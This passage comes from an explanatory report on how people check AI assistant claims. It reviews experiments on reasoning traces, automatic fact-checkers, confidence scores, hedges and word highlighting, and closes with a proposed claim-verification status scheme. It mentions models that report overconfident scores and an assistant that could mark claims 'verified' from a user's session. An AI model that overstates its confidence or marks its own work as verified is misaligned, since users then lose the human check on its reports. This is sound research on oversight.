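These experiments used quite different tasks and texts. The table includes the one by Palod and colleagues, which compared raw traces with summaries.

| Study | Users | Task | Reasoning shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 752 people online, most with some hiring experience | Hiring invented candidates | Rewritten summaries that support the recommendation |
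| Park and colleagues | 800 US crowdworkers | Moral judgements about images | Short chains, clean or with one planted error |
| Felder and colleagues | 18 people from a university | Three easy problems | A raw trace and two structured views |
| Schröppel | 80 people online | School-level maths | Ordinary and structured steps |
| Palod and colleagues | About 25 high-school graduates per group | Hard entrance-exam questions in maths and science | A raw trace or a summary |

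None of them observed professionals checking AI output in their own work.

Palod and colleagues chose questions that participants could understand but mostly could not solve. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
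| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing the raw trace raised acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 percentage points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones. These results are more favourable to traces than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the comparison for wrong answers has a margin of error of roughly 14 points either way, and a sizeable rise in overreliance remains possible.

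The participants' ratings are a better reason to worry about persuasion. After each judgement, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the raw trace helpful, they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, accepting about 89% of the correct answers and 84% of the wrong ones (figures calculated from the published percentages). When they didn't, they accepted about 53% and 22%. The ratings came after the judgements, so some participants may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its answer. Still, feeling that they understand the reasoning seems a poor reason for users to skip the check.

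Showing a model's reasoning is meant to help users find bad steps, and sometimes they can. In the experiment with planted errors, people who reported an error in a flawed chain rated their trust lower (1.99) than people who missed it (3.12). An answer without reasoning would have given them less to object to. Showing reasoning works best when the mistake is in the text and the reader can recognise it, as with a contradiction or a wrong sum.

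The hiring task had no such mistake for participants to find. The AI's reasoning about education and experience could be sensible, but it left out personality fit. Participants knew this and still gave personality fit too little weight once they had read a plausible argument about the other two scores. Omissions were also the errors that people most often missed in the moral judgements. The buyer could catch the guess about auditors' notices by reading the trace, but could easily overlook that the recall register had not been searched.

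## Automatic checks and the verdicts they display

The buyer could also let software compare each claim with its source. An automatic check puts a tick, a colour or a short verdict beside each claim, so the buyer can start with those that seem to have a problem. How much reading the buyer can safely skip depends on how often the verdicts are wrong, which the marks don't show.

### From a comparison to a verdict

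A checker works on what the tracing steps produce: a self-contained claim and a few candidate passages. It decides whether the passages settle the claim. Researchers treat this as a problem of natural language inference, in which one text can entail another, refute it or do neither. That gives three possible verdicts:

- "Supported" means that the passages give good reason to accept the whole claim. The certificate claim would get this verdict, because the certificate carries the date.
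- "Contradicted" means that the passages and the claim can't both be right. The audit claim would get this verdict from the notice postponing the audit.
- "Not found" means that the passages don't settle the claim. The recall claim would get this verdict.

A verdict covers only the passages that the checker received. If the search missed the recall register, the checker would return "not found" whether or not the supplier had any recalls. If the search retrieved only the half of the auditor's notice that covers the paperwork review, the checker could reasonably return "supported" for the audit claim.

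Products often merge these verdicts. Google's Gemini app had a "double-check" feature that searched the web for content on each statement in an answer and then coloured the statements. In March 2026, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps* gave the colours these meanings:

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Green | Google Search found content that is likely similar to the statement |
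| Orange | Google Search found content that is likely different, or found nothing relevant |
| None | There is too little information to evaluate the statement, or it isn't meant to be factual |

Orange therefore covered both "contradicted" and "not found", much like VeriTrail's "not fully supported". If the supplier's documents were public, the audit claim and the recall claim could both turn orange. Green meant only that the linked content was likely similar to the statement, which, as with PaperTrail's similarity threshold, is not the same as supporting it. Google also warned that Gemini had not necessarily used the linked content to write the answer.

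Google described the feature in stronger terms elsewhere. Its safety site listed it as "Built-in fact checking", and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Gemini Adds Related Content & Verification Links* quotes the company as saying that it "verifies responses". According to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, an example in a set of design guidelines, the progress messages ended with "Check completed". A user who saw that message and then a green sentence could easily think that the sentence had been checked and found true.

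Google appears to have since withdrawn the feature. Its current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, covers only links, which users can open in a side panel from a Sources button. "Double-check" disappeared from the page's title in late May 2026, and Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the following two months don't announce or explain a removal. Gemini's users now get sources without a verdict on each statement and have to make the comparison themselves.

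### How much a flag tells the user

Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims and 10 of them are wrong. A checker flags 8 of the wrong claims but also flags 9 of the 90 correct ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Correct claims | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Although this checker catches 80% of the errors and clears 90% of the correct claims, only 8 of the 17 claims it flags are wrong (47%), so a flagged claim is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Of the 83 unflagged claims, 2 are wrong (2.4%).

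A flag is most useful as a reason to open the source. A user who rejected every flagged claim without reading it would make the right decision on 89 claims, compared with 90 for a user who ignored the checker and accepted everything. The first user would accept far fewer wrong claims, with overreliance of 20% instead of 100%, but would also reject 9 good ones.

The inequality for when a check is worth the time shows how much the flags help. With the earlier figures (an 80% chance that the user's own check finds the error, and 200 minutes lost if the error is missed), checking a claim saves an average of 16 minutes without an automatic checker. With one, it saves about 75 minutes for a flagged claim and just under four for an unflagged claim. If a check takes five minutes, the user saves time by opening the sources for the 17 flagged claims and leaving the other 83 alone. That policy is sensible,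 but it leaves two wrong claims unchecked. If those two are about safety, the loss from accepting them may be well over 200 minutes, and the unflagged claims need checking too.

The same checker gives less useful flags when the assistant makes fewer mistakes:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Flagged claims that are wrong | Unflagged claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
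| 30% | 77% | 8.7% |

With a very accurate assistant, more than nine flags in ten are false alarms, and users might reasonably start to ignore them. With a poor one, about one unflagged claim in eleven is wrong. Customers therefore can't work out how likely a ticked claim is to be correct if a company publishes only the checker's detection rate.

More than half of VeriTrail's negative verdicts on book summaries were also wrong at its strictest setting, so the invented rates are not unusually pessimistic.

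The calculation also treats "unsupported" and "wrong" as the same, though they often aren't. The table shows what the buyer could conclude from each display.

| Display | What the buyer can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Software judged that a passage backs the claim, so an error is less likely than before | Whether the software read the passage correctly, and whether the source is right |
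| Contradicted | There is a passage that the buyer should read before deciding | Whether the mistake is in the claim, the source or the check |
| Not found | The passages that the software searched did not settle the claim | Whether the claim is true, and whether the software searched the right place |
| No mark | Nothing, unless the interface explains why some claims have no mark | Everything, though a reader may assume that an unmarked claim has passed |

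### An experiment with articles, passages and explanations

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, tested the effect of giving people a model's explanation instead of the evidence. They recruited 162 US adults online and had each judge 15 answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. The five answers for each article covered the location of the study, the technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each answer as correct or incorrect and rated how sure they were.

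GPT-OSS:20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, wrote the answers. One of the researchers checked its first set and found no mistakes, so the team asked the model for a second set that was plausible but wrong. For an article on a Scottish grouse, the correct main finding was that feeding predators elsewhere had cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The wrong version reported a 35% rise in breeding success. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

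The researchers assigned 54 people to each of three groups. Only the first group could open the full article, and they could also search it. The second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, as ranked by BM25, a standard search formula. The third saw an explanation written by a language model.

| Measure | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
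| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Trust in the supporting information (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.08), and neither did confidence. The explanation took little more than half as long as the article. But people who saw explanations accepted far more answers than the others did, and more than the roughly 70% that were correct.

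### How many wrong answers people accepted

The published averages are enough to estimate overreliance in each group. Acceptance counts the correct answers that people accepted plus the wrong ones that they accepted. Accuracy counts the correct answers that they accepted plus the wrong ones that they rejected. Subtracting one from the other removes the correct answers, and if *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, the result rearranges to:

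Overreliance = (acceptance − accuracy + *w*) ÷ 2*w*

For the explanation group, with *w* at exactly 30%, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.30) ÷ 0.60, or about 60%. A similar calculation gives underreliance. These figures are calculated from the averages, and Irons and colleagues don't state them in this form.

| Derived rate | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
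| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Thirty percent of 15 answers is 4.5, so the true share of wrong answers must have varied between participants. If participants saw four or five wrong answers on average, the overreliance figures would change by up to about four percentage points, which doesn't affect the comparison.

Irons and colleagues also analysed accuracy on the wrong answers alone, and their results agree with the derived rates. The explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups. The gap was larger against the passage group (1.78 standard deviations) than against the article group (1.18), as in the table.

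This didn't show in overall accuracy because 70% of the answers were correct and the explanation group accepted almost all of those. The overall acceptance rate can mislead in the same way. The article group accepted 71.5% of answers, close to the rate of about 70% that Irons and colleagues treat as a sign of appropriate reliance, but it still accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers. The total stayed near 70% because the group also rejected nearly as many correct answers as it accepted wrong ones.

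Passages seem the best of the three for catching errors, but they also cause more false alarms. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If these rates held for an assistant that gets 10% of answers wrong, then per 100 answers, people shown passages would accept about 4 fewer wrong ones and reject about 13 more correct ones than people shown explanations. Passages would then be the better choice if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, which is probably the case in a supplier audit.

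The groups differed mainly on the longer answers. They were about equally accurate on the location and the technology, which usually took a few words. On the threats, findings and recommendations, people with the article were significantly more accurate than people with an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The split by answer type was exploratory. Irons and colleagues speculate that some people rejected an answer when the passages didn't contain enough to confirm it.

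### What the explanation group was told

This experiment provides limited evidence about automatic checkers because the explanation was not a real check. Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI will check the answer" and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. In fact, they used the same model that had written the answers, and prompted it to "justify why this answer is appropriate".

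Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to give the explanation some weight, because an independent check that supports an answer is evidence for it. A justification written to order provides very little evidence. This group could not open the article, so anyone who doubted an explanation could judge it only by its own text. The 60% therefore measures how people respond to one-sided advocacy when they believe it is a check and can't look at the source.

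For some of the wrong answers, the model did not follow the instruction and explained why the answer was incorrect. Irons and colleagues kept those explanations. Participants presumably rejected many of the answers that came with them, so they probably accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers that the model defended.

A real checker would flag more of the wrong answers, so it would probably lead to less overreliance than in this experiment. The experiment is more informative about the errors that a checker misses, such as the 2 unflagged wrong claims in the invented example. If the software displays a fluent argument for those claims, most users will probably accept them. The sample may also overstate how often everyday users open the supporting information, because the analysis excluded people who repeatedly failed to open it.

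People trusted the explanations no more than the article or the passages, but they trusted the AI's answers more when an explanation came with them. Across all participants, trust in the answers was correlated with accepting them (0.57), while trust in the supporting information was not (0.06). Irons and colleagues suggest that the explanations led people to accept more answers, and that people then inferred that the system must be accurate. A company that asked its staff only whether they trusted the checker would not detect the explanations' effect on trust in the answers.

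Irons and colleagues explain the results with earlier research on automation, which found that automating the collection of information, as showing passages does, tends to help, while automating the decision, as showing a verdict does, makes people worse at noticing errors. This fits the results, but one group also read passages from the article while the other read an explanation written by a model. A test of the theory would therefore need to show a verdict together with the passages behind it.

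### A claim that the data could not settle

People who can inspect the evidence themselves may treat a verdict more carefully. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people fact-check an article about the film industry against a table of 1,724 films. Their browser extension offered an automatic check, an AI chat, a view of the raw table and a chart builder. Participants chose which claims to investigate and which tools to use.

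The automatic check first rewrites the claim so that it makes sense on its own. It then writes and runs code to test the claim against the data, draws a chart, and displays a verdict badge with a confidence score and the reasoning behind the verdict. The possible verdicts are "verified", "misleading" and "unverifiable". "Unverifiable" means that the data can neither prove nor disprove the claim, much like "not found".

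The researchers had planted six claims in the article, of which three were true, two misleading and one unverifiable. The table compares the researchers' labels with those from the check and the participants, for the 79 cases that had all three.

| Type of claim | Cases | Automatic check agreed | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 45 | 44 | 42 |
| Misleading | 29 | 12 | 15 |
| Unverifiable | 5 | 0 | 3 |
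| All | 79 | 56 (71%) | 60 (76%) |

The check was almost perfect on true claims and poor on the others. It called the unverifiable claim either verified or misleading every time. One claim and five cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the failure is worrying because a checker that always gives a verdict makes missing evidence look like evidence. One possible reason is that code written to test a claim will usually return some number, even if the number doesn't answer the question. The recall claim has the same problem, since a program could count the recalls mentioned in the supplier's own documents, find none and report "verified".

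Most of the mistakes on misleading claims came from a single claim. It correctly stated that dramas had the highest average rating, but concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling, which goes well beyond the data. A checker that mainly checks the number will pass the whole sentence, and many participants passed it too.

Participants rarely stopped checking once they saw the badge. In 55 instances they opened the chart builder after an automatic check had finished, often to see whether the data supported its verdict. One participant gave up on the automatic check for the rest of the session after it returned a wrong verdict. Others ignored the broken charts it often produced but kept trusting its written conclusions, although a broken chart might also indicate an error in the analysis.

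These habits are probably more careful than most people's. The participants were university-educated, used AI almost daily and had a lot of experience with charts, and the session was about fact-checking. Even so, their final verdicts were only slightly closer to the researchers' than the automatic verdicts were. Thinh and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic verdicts may have anchored the participants.

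### Whether a second model makes the same mistakes

Some participants took agreement between two AI tools as strong evidence, although both tools ran on the same model, GPT-4.1. One participant said they were "mostly sure it is correct" if both tools gave the same answer.

Agreement means less if the tools share a misreading. In the invented example, the checker misses 20% of wrong claims. Its developer may have measured this rate on a test set, while half of the assistant's real mistakes come from misreadings that the checker would repeat. In that case, the checker would miss 6 of the 10 wrong claims, including all 5 that come from shared misreadings and 1 of the rest. Of the 87 unflagged claims, 6 would then be wrong (6.9%), instead of 2 out of 83 (2.4%), with no change in what the buyer sees.

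Adding a second checker doesn't solve this if it shares the misreading. Two checkers with independent errors would together miss an average of 0.4 of every 10 wrong claims. If both repeat the 5 shared mistakes, they would miss an average of 5.2.

Neither experiment measured how often two models err together. In the study by Irons and colleagues, one model wrote both the answers and the explanations, but it defended wrong answers largely because the prompt told it to. Those answers were also deliberate inventions rather than mistakes. A model that has invented a false location on request can probably recognise it as false when it rereads the article, but it may well repeat a genuine misreading. Tests with planted errors could therefore overstate how well a checker would catch an assistant's natural mistakes.

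Disagreement between two tools can be informative even when both use the same model. A participant in the film study got different correlation figures from the automatic check and the chat, and rightly asked why, since either at least one figure was wrong or the tools had calculated different things.

A checker from another company would avoid mistakes that only one model makes, but it would not help when an ambiguous passage misleads most models or a search gives both models the wrong document. The checker is more independent if it also uses different evidence or a different method. For the supplier, ordinary software could compare the date in the claim with the date on the certificate, and a separate search could check the recall register directly.

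People can also lose their independence when they check a claim. A buyer who sees a green tick before opening the auditor's notice may read the notice with the answer already in mind. Nine of the 22 participants in the film study mostly started with an AI verdict and then confirmed it by hand. A chart of the average ratings would have confirmed the figure for dramas, and a reader could easily have accepted the bad conclusion about audiences along with it.

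## Confidence scores and expressions of uncertainty

A confidence indicator rates each claim on a scale, whereas an automatic check sorts claims into a few verdicts. An interface could put 94% beside the certificate claim and 60% beside the recall claim, so the buyer knows which to look at first. This helps only if claims with higher scores are right more often and the buyer knows what the score measures.

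### What a confidence score can stand for

"94% confident" beside the certificate claim could mean at least three things.

| Meaning | What 94% would mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being correct | Of many claims with this score, 94% are true | The score may be too high for this kind of claim |
| Agreement among sources | 94% of the sources that address the claim support it | The sources may have copied one another |
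| Fidelity to a source | The claim very probably matches the certificate | The certificate may be wrong or out of date |

Confidence scores that measure different things can differ a lot for the same claim. If an assistant correctly copied the date from a certificate the supplier had forged, its fidelity score should be near 100%, even though the claim would be false. If five trade websites repeated the supplier's press release, they would agree completely, but the claim would have only one origin.

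### How systems compute it

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, divide the methods for language models into three groups.

One group uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each token as it writes. To score a whole word, the researchers average the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

Word uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the word's tokens)

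If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its uncertainty is about 29%. This figure measures uncertainty about the wording, which may have little to do with uncertainty about the facts. If "passed" and "completed" are equally likely in the audit claim, each has a probability of at most 50% and looks uncertain, even though both mean that the audit took place.

In the second group, the developer prompts the model to output a percentage with its answer. This is easy, but the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of the answer.

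Methods in the third group ask the model the same question several times and compare the meanings of the answers. If the model answers nine times out of ten that the supplier passed its audit, the score might be 90%. A wrong answer would score 100% if the model made the same misreading every time.

Agreement and fidelity scores compare the claim with documents, so they also depend on the steps that produce an evidence chain: searching for documents and testing whether they support the claim.

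### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of claims that turn out to be right. Among claims scored at 70%, for example, 70% should be correct. Suppose an assistant makes 100 claims and gives each one of two scores:

| Displayed confidence | Claims | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 54 | 90% | 5 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |

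This assistant is overconfident at both levels. The expected calibration error, a common summary, averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each by its share of the claims. Here it is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

A five-point gap between a confidence score and the real accuracy can change a decision. With the detection rate and loss from the earlier examples, a check saves an average of eight minutes if the claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and 16 minutes if the chance is 10%. A buyer who trusted a score of 95% when the real figure was 90% would skip a ten-minute check that was worth doing.

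A score can be well calibrated and still not help the buyer decide which claims to check first. If an assistant gets 80 of 100 claims right and scores every one at 80%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the likely errors from the rest. A second assistant with the same accuracy might score 50 claims at 98%, of which 49 are right, and the other 50 at 62%, of which 31 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and 19 of its 20 errors are among the claims scored at 62%.

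Calibration is also an average, so, like a single trust rating, it can hide a weakness on one kind of claim, such as claims about recalls. Finding that weakness requires many scored claims of that kind with known answers.

Villavicencio and colleagues describe language models' confidence scores as often too high even when the answer is wrong, and *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) concludes that models systematically fail to represent their uncertainty. Neither paper shows how well newer models are calibrated, because the first paper's experiment used GPT-4o mini and the second paper is from early 2024.

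### What users take confidence to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, combined interviews, a survey and a large experiment. In the interviews, they showed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, first with high and then with low confidence.

All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed on what that meant. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. For one person it meant "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between these meanings during the same interview.

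The researchers warn that someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" will probably check less than someone who reads it as "85% likely correct". They did not test this, and a sample of eight young people is too small to show how common the misreading is. The warning still seems right, because someone who reads the score correctly expects 15 errors in every 100 such answers, while someone who thinks the answers are verified expects none. The researchers suggest that interfaces explain what the score represents and what it is based on.

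Not everyone took the score as a reason to stop researching. One interviewee said it would help decide "how much research I should put in myself", which is how buyers should use it.

### How often people say they check

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least monthly in May 2025. Almost all (94.7%) said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did.

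"Some of the time" could mean checking one answer a year or checking nearly every answer, so the 94.7% figure is compatible with the very low click rates in the Google browsing data. People gave middling answers when asked whether they assume AI responses are accurate until proven otherwise (3.10 out of 5) and whether they often double-check (3.41).

The most common ways of checking were to search online, review the chatbot's sources and look at what other people had said on the topic. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common. Yet 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, and 59% said the same even for everyday questions such as recipes. People seem to want this information but either don't think to ask for it or don't expect much from the reply.

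When asked why they double-checked, 58.5% said they wanted to be sure for themselves that the information was accurate, 52.2% wanted to be sure before passing it on, and only 38.9% mentioned high stakes.

### An experiment with one screenshot

In June 2025, the researchers showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a single chatbot answer. It covered the care of a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Some people saw no indicator. Others saw one of five:

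- a label reading high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with wording such as "Plant experts agree"

People rated the answer, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust and overall impression again.

Before participants learned the answer, the type of indicator explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust that remained after accounting for topic and correctness. Confidence labels and source icons led to significantly more trust than percentages, but no indicator differed detectably from showing no indicator. Most interviewees had preferred percentages because they seemed exact, so asking users which design they like may be a poor way to predict which one they will trust.

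The level of confidence had a clearer effect than the format, though still a small one. The researchers assigned confidence levels without regard to the truth. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 out of 5, about as much as actual correctness did.

Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust, while correctness had an effect of nearly two standard deviations.

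Trust fell further after high-confidence answers (by an average of 0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41), and the size of this difference depended on whether the answer was right. Warren and colleagues conclude that a confident error is especially damaging and that cautious scores may be safer. This fits with the interviews, in which one person said they would be "very mad" about a confident error and would probably stop using AI. But the trust figures measure the change from the first rating to the second, and high confidence had improved the first impression, so some of the extra fall may only have cancelled that improvement. Cautious scores also do harm if they lead people to reject correct answers.

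The experiment measured perceptions of one screenshot, and participants had no decision to make and no link to open. Because the high and low confidence scores were equally arbitrary, the experiment can't show whether a well-calibrated score would help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that indicators work less well for medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between confidence level and topic.

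### "I'm not sure, but…"

An assistant can also express doubt in words, and there is evidence about how this affects decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Some of these researchers later tested the fictitious Theta. Three of the four groups saw answers from an AI search engine that was wrong half the time, and the fourth had no AI. For two of the groups with AI, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). Everyone could use any other resources.

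| | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |

First-person hedges reduced agreement and raised accuracy, both significantly. The effects of general hedges went in the same direction but could be due to chance. Overreliance was 67% without hedges and 52% with first-person ones, so people still accepted about half of the wrong answers. The last two rows come from an exploratory analysis.

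When the AI was right, a general hedge on that answer cut participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, a drop that the group averages don't show. A first-person hedge cut it by only three or four points. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. A system should do better if it hedges mainly when it is wrong, but hedging mainly on correct answers would do harm.

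Hedging some answers also affects how people read the rest. People who saw occasional first-person hedges caught 43.6% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. The first-person hedges may have made people more careful even with unhedged answers, although one participant in that group said, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." General hedges had no such effect, and people who saw them caught 32.8%.

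People shown first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25), although their beliefs about its trustworthiness did not detectably change. A company that tracks how much customers like its product might therefore remove the hedges, even though they improved decisions.

### Hedges and bad citations

The medical experiment found no clear effect of hedges on clicking links, but a small pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, presented at a workshop in November 2025, found a large one. They gave six people trivia questions with answers from a chatbot, half of them wrong. Some answers began "I'm not sure…", and each had a citation that either supported it or was plainly unrelated. Participants could click "View Source" but could not search the web.

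Participants opened the source 70% of the time when the answer was hedged and 30% when it wasn't. After opening it, they adopted 58% of the answers with matching citations and 16% of those with unrelated ones.

The effect on overall adoption was much smaller. A hedge lowered adoption from 60% to 50% when the citation was unrelated, and from 63.3% to 56.7% when it matched. Sohn and colleagues take this as evidence that hedges work selectively. But each condition had 60 trials, so the drops amount to six and four answers, and the researchers report no significance tests.

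The results are also hard to reconcile with one another. If the rates apply to all trials pooled, then when participants left a source unopened, they adopted nearly every answer if the source was unrelated but only about 60% if it matched. People who haven't opened a source shouldn't know whether it matches. Averaging across six participants may explain some of this.

Adoption isn't reported separately for correct and incorrect answers, either. Some of the rejections may have been mistakes, because an answer with an unrelated citation could still be correct. The auditor's notice is about the right supplier and audit, so the mismatch is much harder to spot than with a page on another subject.

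### Highlighting uncertain words

A single score for the recommendation would not show the buyer which of its three claims was doubtful. An interface can instead colour the words to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people, split between ordinary advice, highlighted advice and two other designs. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The highlighting marked words with a probability below about 61% in pink and those below about 37% in a stronger red.

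| Logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer | Ordinary advice | Highlighted advice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept own answer when the advice was wrong | 44% | 62% |
| Switched when the advice was right | 66% | 52% |

Only the improvement in the first row was significant, but the loss in the second was nearly as large (*p* = 0.1). A similar loss in the bean task was significant when the researchers counted only people who adopted the advice almost completely (a fall from 47% to 30%). If both changes on the logic questions are real, then for advice that is wrong 10% of the time, highlighting would prevent about 2 bad switches and about 13 good ones in every 100 disagreements. Final accuracy did not change significantly. People had initially answered only 36% of the logic questions correctly, so keeping their own answer against wrong advice often didn't help.

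People who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence in their answers also rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. Bo and colleagues suggest that the added information may have been too confusing to use well.

Highlighting can have the opposite effect on agreement. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty, one saw a single score for the answer, one saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and one saw each word shaded according to its uncertainty. The two right-hand columns below are calculated from the published averages with the formula used for the animal articles.

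| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Final answer correct | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 52% | 17% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 54% | 23% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 52% | 19% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 64.8% | 58% | 12% |

Shading the words significantly raised agreement, apparently for both right and wrong answers, which would explain why accuracy did not improve. None of the differences in accuracy was significant.

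The two experiments may disagree because Bo and colleagues' participants had already committed to an answer they could fall back on. Another possible explanation is that text with mostly pale words looks reassuring. Neither experiment tested these explanations. The choice of what to highlight probably matters too. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers worked faster when the highlighting marked code they were likely to need to edit. That is closer to what a user wants to know than the probability of a word.

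People who saw a diagram with a score for each step opened a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability without going elsewhere. If so, they judged it no better than people who had no scores, and they were less sure of their own answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25). The scores came from the model that had written the answers, so people who consulted them instead of a link were relying on the model's assessment of its own answers.

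## Labels that say a claim is still to be verified

A "to be verified" label shows that a claim still needs checking, whereas a confidence score estimates how likely the claim is to be true. The certificate claim could score 99% and still need the label because nobody has opened the certificate. Once the buyer has read it and recorded a judgement, the interface should remove the label, even if the model's score hasn't changed.

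A "to be verified" label doesn't mean that the claim is wrong. If an assistant is right 90% of the time and every new claim starts with the label, 90% of the newly labelled claims are true. The label is also much harder to mistake for a finished check than a high confidence score is, but it doesn't show who should check the claim or how far they have got.

### A status for every claim

A fuller design gives each claim one of five verification statuses. The version in the table is a worked example, not a published standard.

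| Status | What has happened | Who can set it | What the buyer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | Nobody has compared the claim with evidence, and neither has any software | Software, by default | To be verified |
| Automatically checked | Software has compared the claim with sources and stored a verdict | Software | To be verified, with the software's verdict |
| Under review | A named person has taken on the check but has not recorded a judgement | That person | To be verified, with the reviewer's name |
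| Verified by a named person | That person has compared the claim with adequate evidence and accepted it | That person | Verified, with the name, date and supporting passage |
| Rejected | A named person has compared the claim with evidence and decided that nobody should rely on it | That person | Rejected, with the reason |

Two parts of this design have some backing. W3C's provenance model can record who or what did a check, and experiments with news headlines, discussed below, support showing a status on both verified and unverified claims. The five statuses and the rules for moving between them are part of the worked example.

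The first three statuses keep the "to be verified" label because no person has finished checking the claim. "Under review" mainly prevents two colleagues from doing the same work and doesn't make the claim any more certain. A reviewer who can't settle the question returns the claim to its earlier status and notes what they tried.

A verified claim includes the name of the person who signed it off and the passage that supports it. The name shows who is responsible, but a professional can sign off a claim without reading the source, so the passage is there to let a second person repeat the check.

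### Rules for changing the status

**Only a person can mark a claim "verified" or "rejected".** They must do so from their own account and include the passage they consulted. This rule is harder to enforce when an assistant can operate the browser, because the assistant could press the button while the buyer is logged in. The company would have to block the assistant from that part of the system.

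**An edit to the claim or its source returns the claim to "unchecked".** A judgement applies only to the texts the reviewer compared. If someone changes "valid until 2027" to "valid until 2028", or the supplier uploads a new certificate, nobody has compared the new pair. Software can detect such edits by storing a copy of both texts with the judgement. Even correcting a comma resets the status, so the system should keep the old judgement in the history and let the reviewer reconfirm it quickly.

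Some claims can become false even if nobody edits them. A search of the recall register in March doesn't show whether a product was recalled in April, so a verified claim about recalls also needs an expiry date.

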